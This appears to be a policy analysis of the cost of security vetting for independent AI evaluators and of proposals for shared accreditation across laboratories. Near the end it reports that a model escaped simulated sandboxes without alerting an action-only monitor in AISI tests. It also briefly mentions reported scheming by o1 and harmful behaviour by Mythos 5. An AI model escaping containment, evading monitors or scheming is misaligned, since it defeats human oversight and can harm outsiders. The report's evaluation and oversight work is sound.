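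Working with the second laboratory could cost far more under OpenAI's 2026 ban on simultaneous work for rival laboratories. If OpenAI refused an exception and the nonprofit hired a second engineer to keep the projects separate, the extra $150,000 or more would more than double the low estimate. Running the tests one after the other would be much cheaper, if both laboratories could wait.

### Has cost kept anyone out?

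No evaluator appears to have said publicly that it was refused access, or gave up seeking it, because it could not afford the security controls. The known delays have other causes, such as high demand for Anthropic's Red Team Access and the verification error at OpenAI.

Published complaints are mostly about other obstacles. Stanford HAI describes researchers deterred by terms of service and account suspensions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outside access still depends on the developer's discretion. A British government paper from 2025, quoted by Hurel and colleagues, says evaluators "struggle to access the information they need" and attributes this to commercial sensitivity, security and privacy risks, and a lack of established practice.

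Hurel and colleagues come closest to addressing this cost. They think perceived security risks may be holding back outside evaluation by making laboratories cautious, but they do not estimate what their proposed security assessment would cost an evaluator.

The lack of known cases proves little, because a group that drops an application has no reason to announce it and laboratories do not publish their refusals. Organisations that get deep access tend to be established. METR, which works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, had about four times Palisade's income in 2024. This pattern may be because cost keeps small groups out, or because laboratories prefer experienced evaluators. Laboratories could help settle the question by publishing how many applicants withdraw after seeing the security requirements, and how large those applicants are.

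The first-year cost would be perhaps a tenth of a small nonprofit's spending, which could easily lead it to decide not to apply. This is inferred from the budget and is not a documented pattern.

### Ways to cut the bill

Requesting less access is the best place to start. OpenAI's 2026 rules apply to the systems and people that handle its confidential data, so the nonprofit has fewer machines to secure and fewer people to screen if transcripts stay on the laboratory's servers and only approved scores leave. This approach creates no financial tie to the laboratory, but it makes the nonprofit depend on the laboratory to preserve the evidence, and the nonprofit may have to give up some questions. It should still request any access its claim requires, such as access to the helpful-only model in the virology test.

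**Borrowing equipment**, as Transluce is doing at OpenAI, saves less than it seems to. Borrowed laptops would save the ten-person nonprofit at most $15,000 in the first year. It would save more by keeping confidential data off its own systems, which it can often do without borrowing anything.

Borrowed equipment also gives the laboratory some power over the evaluator, because the laboratory may be able to see the evaluator's notes and drafts and can ask for the laptops back. The contract should bar the laboratory from reading working notes except to investigate a security incident, and the evaluator should keep its own copy of any scripts it wrote beforehand.

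Working on the laboratory's premises can also cost more in staff time than it saves in equipment. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, which adds up to two years of one person's work. At the pay assumed here, that time costs $300,000 to $500,000. A ten-person nonprofit that did the same would have four people left for its other work.

Gifts from laboratories can be large compared with these budgets. The *Financial Transparency* page of MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, lists a gift from OpenAI of ChatGPT and Codex access worth an estimated $120,000 in March 2026, nearly as much as the low estimate for the whole first year. An evaluator that accepts such a gift should also disclose it, but could still come to rely on it.

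A larger host institution, such as a university, may already have insurance, managed laptops and lawyers. MATS operated under a fiscal sponsor, BERI, before becoming an independent charity. A host can make an evaluator less dependent on laboratories, but it may have its own research contracts with them. Its lawyers may also accept a confidentiality clause that the evaluator would have opposed.

Hosts also charge fees. If a host took 7% of a $1.5 million budget, the nonprofit would pay $105,000 a year, more than the low estimate for a later year. The nonprofit would usually do better to arrange a partnership for one project than to move the whole organisation.

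Sharing a security lead is more promising. Four nonprofits could jointly employ one full-time person for $37,500 to $62,500 each per year. A quarter of the lead's time might be enough for each nonprofit, because the lead could write one set of policies and adapt it for each group.

This arrangement has little effect on independence from laboratories, but a single stolen login could expose all four nonprofits. The arrangement could also breach OpenAI's ban on simultaneous work if the lead had access to confidential data. The lead should therefore manage accounts and laptops without being able to open test results, and the nonprofits should get each laboratory's written approval for it.

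Security grants can protect a nonprofit's research budget, although they do not reduce the cost itself. The best source is a foundation with no stake in an AI laboratory. If a grant covered only one year, the nonprofit would have to pay at least $83,300 the following year, so funders should commit to several years or pay for a shared security lead.

A nonprofit can also charge the laboratory. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges for its services "to avoid subsidizing private actors" and gives discounts to nonprofits and public bodies. This is fair, because a laboratory that demands an audit benefits from it. But charging makes the evaluator more dependent on the company it is testing, so foundation funding is a better way to cover security costs.

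### The cheapest workable combination

The nonprofit can cut its costs substantially without taking a laboratory's money by naming only four people to work on the tests, reading transcripts on the laboratories' servers using borrowed laptops, and sharing a security lead with three other groups. Instead of a SOC 2 report, it could offer a smaller independent review, budgeted at $3,000 to $10,000. OpenAI's 2026 rules allow an equivalent review, but its 2025 rules require an independent auditor to use a recognised industry standard, so the nonprofit should get the laboratory's agreement before paying for anything.

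| Item | Original first year | Reduced first year | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit, preparation and amendments | $13,000–78,000 | $3,000–18,000 | A smaller review; the high figure keeps the software |
| Penetration test | $6,000–20,000 | $2,400–10,000 | Two to five days, because fewer systems handle confidential data |
| Device management | $6,000–26,000 | $6,000–11,000 | No new laptops |
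| Background and identity checks | $2,000–10,000 | $800–4,000 | Four people |
| Legal review | $12,000–48,000 | $12,000–48,000 | Nothing |
| Insurance | $4,000–20,000 | $4,000–20,000 | Nothing |
| Security lead | $62,500–125,000 | $37,500–62,500 | Quarter-time, shared by four groups |
| Researchers' time | $22,800–105,000 | $16,800–80,000 | Training for four people; the same work for each laboratory |
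| **Total** | **$128,300–432,000** | **$82,500–253,500** | |

The first-year cost falls by 36–41%, to between 5% and 17% of Palisade's 2024 spending. Each later year would cost about $48,000 to $188,000 if the nonprofit screened one new person a year and needed the security lead for five to ten hours a week.

The nonprofit should not cut spending on legal review, because the contract protects its right to publish. Sharing a security lead saves the most in both estimates, so the plan depends heavily on finding three other groups willing to share one. If a laboratory insisted on a SOC 2 report, the total would rise by $10,000 to $60,000.

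Legal review, applications and negotiation for the two laboratories now make up 29–43% of the total cost. The nonprofit can do little to reduce these costs on its own, because they depend on how much the laboratories' requirements differ.

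## Sharing one vetting standard across laboratories

A nonprofit that applies to a second laboratory, such as Anthropic after OpenAI, has to prove many of the same things again, including its registration, its staff's identities and its laptop settings. If one body checked these and every laboratory accepted the result, the nonprofit could spend more of its time on testing. No such arrangement appears to exist yet, though several groups have proposed parts of one.

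Only some of the vetting could be shared.

| Check once for every laboratory | Decide for each project |
|---|---|
| Registration, ownership and main funders | Which model, and how much access |
| Staff identities and background checks | Who takes part, and whether their other work conflicts |
| Device management, sign-in and audit reports | Whether the test environment is sealed |
| Training in handling confidential material | What the evaluator may publish |

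A shared certificate would therefore save paperwork but would not make a test safe.

### What the EU Code requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the closest thing to a common rule. Signing is voluntary, but a laboratory that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the EU AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

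Before release, signatories must have qualified outside evaluators test a model for the severe risks the Code covers, such as help with biological weapons. They can skip this if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed an assessment. The Code sets three conditions for a qualified evaluator:

1. It has expertise in the risk and experience of testing models.
2. It has appropriate internal and external information security.
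3. It has agreed to protect commercially confidential information, if it needs any.

The Code does not name a certificate or an audit that would satisfy the second condition, so each laboratory decides what "appropriate" security means.

A laboratory can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it looked for them early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption creates a bad incentive, because a laboratory can avoid outside evaluation by setting its security requirements so high that nobody qualifies. No laboratory is publicly known to have done this. A public list of evaluators who meet a common standard would make it much harder.

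After release, signatories must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the version with the fewest safeguards and any chain of thought. They must also publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's rules of conduct, and they normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms are much better than those in OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts. The terms also cover almost exactly what the virology nonprofit wants, so it should cite them in its application.

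The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, so a laboratory may face evaluators it did not choose. It is unclear whether the Commission has yet challenged any laboratory over its outside evaluators. The Act gives companies that build on a model a formal right to complain about its developer, but does not extend that right to evaluators the developer has rejected.

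### The competing designs

The Frontier Model Forum, the laboratories' industry body, would leave decisions about outside assessors to its members. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that no prescribed standards exist and that developers currently decide when and how deeply to involve assessors based on where they expect useful results. Assessors may confirm the laboratory's own tests, check its claims by different methods, or supply expertise it lacks. Distinguishing these roles helps in deciding what access an assessor needs, but an evaluator that passes one member's checks gains no standing with another.

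*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage of AVERI, grades audits of AI companies by how much confidence they justify.

| Assurance level | Typical length | What the auditors can see | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an interface, with filters on or off; some internal information | Possible now |
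| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, safety documents, records of decisions, staff interviews | Possible by mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any concern | Not yet |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Enough of the company's systems, hardware and governance to detect deliberate deception | Not yet |

The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

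These levels grade the audit rather than the auditor, so a careful group of five could carry out an AAL-1 audit and a large firm could do an AAL-2 audit badly. The paper proposes a separate accreditation programme to vet auditors. Individuals would show basic competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, then add endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity. Organisations could qualify through their accredited staff and quality controls.

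A nonprofit overseer would then inspect the auditors. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. The overseer could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and could fine auditors or revoke their credentials. Governments would approve its standards, but as a nonprofit it could pay higher salaries than a government agency.

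The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work under such a system. These organisations would also have to submit to its inspections, so the proposal is not purely self-serving.

In the paper by Hurel and colleagues, RUSI's taskforce proposes three "pillars": common language and access tiers, shared standards for secure access, and regular revision as threats change. Common language would be useful because existing schemes label access differently. Charnock and colleagues allow log-probabilities only from their level AL2, while *Frontier AI Auditing* includes logits, the raw scores behind those probabilities, at AAL-1. The US identity standard NIST SP 800-63 already uses "AAL" for the strength of a login, so a contract requiring "AAL-3" could mean either a very secure login or years of white-box access.

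Even with shared terms, someone would still have to approve evaluators. A government could do this through a national accreditation body. The British one, UKAS, already accredits testing laboratories in other industries, charges them fees and has an appeals procedure. Accreditation is the clearest model for a right of appeal, but someone would first have to write a standard for testing AI models.

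The last design builds on US Executive Order 14409, from June 2026. The order sets up a classified test of models' hacking ability. It asks participating developers to give the government any model that meets the test's threshold, up to 30 days before "trusted partners" get it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The order also has no public criteria for trusted partners. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House had not published the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August.

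The federation's proposal would bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. The standards agency NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. This would be a real improvement, but it would do little for independent nonprofits, because they are not federal research centres and the order's trusted-partner status is meant for companies that run critical infrastructure. NIST could help by making independent testing one of the functions that qualify.

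| Design | Who would vet evaluators | Who would pay | Who could appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Each laboratory, using the Code's three conditions | Not settled, but access after release is free | Rejected evaluators have no formal appeal |
| Frontier Model Forum | Each laboratory | Whoever the two sides agree on | Nobody, unless a contract allows it |
| Accreditation with a PCAOB-style overseer | The accreditation programme | Undecided; options include insurers, an industry levy or a pool run by a regulator | Either side, through arbitration, over access and redactions; unclear for a refused credential |
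| RUSI's pillars | Probably each laboratory, using shared standards | Unclear | Unclear |
| Government accreditation | A national accreditation body | Usually the applicant | The applicant |
| Executive Order 14409, with the federation's changes | US agencies, advised by federal research centres | Mainly the US government | Unclear |

Accreditation with an overseer is the most complete of these, but like most of the others it has a gap. An accredited evaluator would still need a laboratory to grant it access, just as a registered accountant still needs a client.

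### Could a laboratory exclude its critics?

The main argument for outside vetting is that a laboratory choosing its own examiners can avoid those it expects to be harsh. This could distort the public record even if every examiner is honest.

Suppose a laboratory can choose among five competent evaluators to measure how often a safeguard fails. The true rate is 10%, but the evaluators' methods differ, and their results are normally distributed around 10% with a standard deviation of three percentage points. The lowest of five such results is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. If the laboratory knows from earlier work whose method gives the lowest figure and hires that evaluator, the expected published rate is about 6.5%.

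All five evaluators would pass any sensible vetting standard, so accreditation alone would not correct the bias. Choosing among them at random would bring the expected figure back to 10%. If the laboratory could first reject one evaluator without giving a reason, and rejected the harshest, the expected figure would be about 9.1%. A shared list with random assignment and one veto would remove most of the bias and still let a laboratory refuse an evaluator it distrusts.

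There is little direct evidence that laboratories exclude critics. METR publicly contradicted Anthropic on 5 November 2026, and OpenAI named METR as an embedded assessor 11 days later. OpenAI also chose Apollo Research, which had reported scheming by o1. But laboratories do not publish their refusals, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that the fear of losing access can soften an evaluator's conclusions even when access is not refused.

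### AISI's loss of access in September 2026

Few evaluators have stronger credentials than AISI, a government body with more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in funding. Yet Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving AISI access, although similar US organisations had it, according to Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing.

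Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Politico in tracing the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, and says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and also explained the request by saying "Because they're American companies". The reports came days after the two laboratories launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) identifies these as the models concerned.

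The dispute was short. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that the administration had reversed its request. On 2 December AISI published results that included a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes the work as part of AISI's pre-deployment testing.

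*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, reports that AISI tested Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off and told it to escape from simulated sandboxes. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts the model made succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with below 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes refusals, and Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of all runs. An evaluator without early access could not have produced this result before release.

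The public explanation for the dispute points to the US government, and AISI's access returned after the government changed its position. It would therefore be wrong to cite the dispute as a case of a laboratory shutting out a critic, although Anthropic had a possible motive, since AISI's July tests had exposed harmful behaviour by Mythos 5 and had themselves gone badly wrong. Anthropic declined to comment on the request.

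Outside vetting would not have helped either. AISI had the skills and the standing but lacked another government's consent. Accreditation by the US government could have made matters worse, because a government that controls the list of accredited evaluators can leave foreign ones off it. This danger is realistic. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that two people told CNBC in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models, although a White House official denied that the administration approves releases.

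*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting several governments appoint and remove the overseer's board members. That would protect the list from any single government, but it could not make an American company defy the US government. A European evaluator might do better to rely on the European Commission, which can appoint its own experts.

### The case for laboratory discretion

A laboratory has good reasons to want the final say. If an accreditor approves a careless evaluator who leaks a jailbreak, the laboratory has to repair the damage, while the accreditor loses only some of its reputation. The laboratory's staff also know their systems best, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. They can tell which interfaces would expose a secret.

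Speed is an even better reason. When an agent starts attacking a stranger's computer, someone has to cut off its access within minutes, and an accreditor that had to hold a hearing first would be too slow.

Separate decisions also limit the effect of a mistake. Suppose four laboratories each wrongly reject 20% of good evaluators, and their errors are independent. Only 0.16% would be rejected by all four, whereas a single shared decision with the same error rate would exclude 20%. Separate decisions work less well against malicious applicants. If each laboratory has a 10% chance of approving a malicious applicant, the chance that at least one of the four does so is 34%. With a shared decision the chance is 10%, but approval would give access to all four.

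A shared standard needs a good appeals process more than a single laboratory's standard does. OpenAI's verification error in August 2026 shut some researchers out of one programme, and they could not appeal. In a shared system, the same error could have shut them out of every laboratory's programme at once.

The case for discretion has limits because laboratories do not bear all the losses. The people Mythos 5 affected in AISI's July tests were outsiders, and the public will also suffer if poor testing lets a dangerous model onto the market. A laboratory's knowledge of its systems helps it decide how to provide access safely, but doesn't make it a neutral judge of who is competent to criticise it. The need for speed justifies suspending access immediately, but not withdrawing it permanently without an explanation.

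A fair division of the work would have a shared body do the slow, factual checks and let each laboratory choose the interface. The laboratory could suspend anyone's access immediately. As under a good contract, it would have to explain the suspension in writing, and a neutral expert with access to its confidential evidence would quickly decide whether the suspension should stand.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes another remedy, which does not require the power to force access. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, counting the refusal against the company's claim. Financial auditors already have rules for qualifying their opinion when a client limits what they can examine. An AI evaluator could do the same now by writing, "We could not confirm this claim because the laboratory refused access to the helpful-only model."

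### How a common standard could entrench large evaluators

A common standard would spare small evaluators the cost of repeated audits, but if it were set too high, it could deny them access at every participating laboratory. At present, a nonprofit that can't meet OpenAI's requirements may still meet another laboratory's.

A shared standard could exclude small organisations, most likely because established evaluators would write the rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, which produced the AEF-1 standard, had eight founding members, including METR and RAND, all in the United States or Britain. People who write a standard start from what their own organisations already do, so a requirement for a full-time security officer would seem modest to someone at RAND even if a group of five found it impossible to meet.

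Rules meant to protect independence can have the same effect. Other industries often treat an auditor as dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An evaluator funded entirely by laboratories would need at least seven equal clients to stay within a 15% limit, and there may not be seven laboratories willing to pay it. A consultancy with thousands of other customers could easily meet the limit, even if it also sold AI services. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that frontier AI may need a higher threshold. Donations would help a nonprofit stay under the limit, but donors may not want to subsidise a laboratory's audits.

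Insurance could be another barrier. Evaluators have far less money than the companies they test, and according to the paper, fear of lawsuits could lead them to turn down the riskiest systems. A standard that required insurance against a major leak would leave those systems to the largest evaluators, whether or not they were the best.

The paper proposes letting people without accreditation do limited technical work on a team led by an accredited auditor. This is a reasonable way for a newcomer to gain experience, but the lead auditor would control the report, so the newcomer should have the right to publish a dissent, subject to the same redaction rules.

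Matching the requirements to the level of access would help more. The virology nonprofit should need proof of identity, secure logins and a signed agreement to read transcripts on a laboratory's servers. The standard should not require a minimum size or number of years in business. Only groups that store sensitive material themselves should need a full security audit.

A levy on laboratories could pay for the rest. Supporting 20 ten-person nonprofits through their first year would cost about $2.6 million to $8.6 million, based on the earlier estimate for one such group. Anthropic alone expects to spend far more than that on its evaluation work with Accenture.
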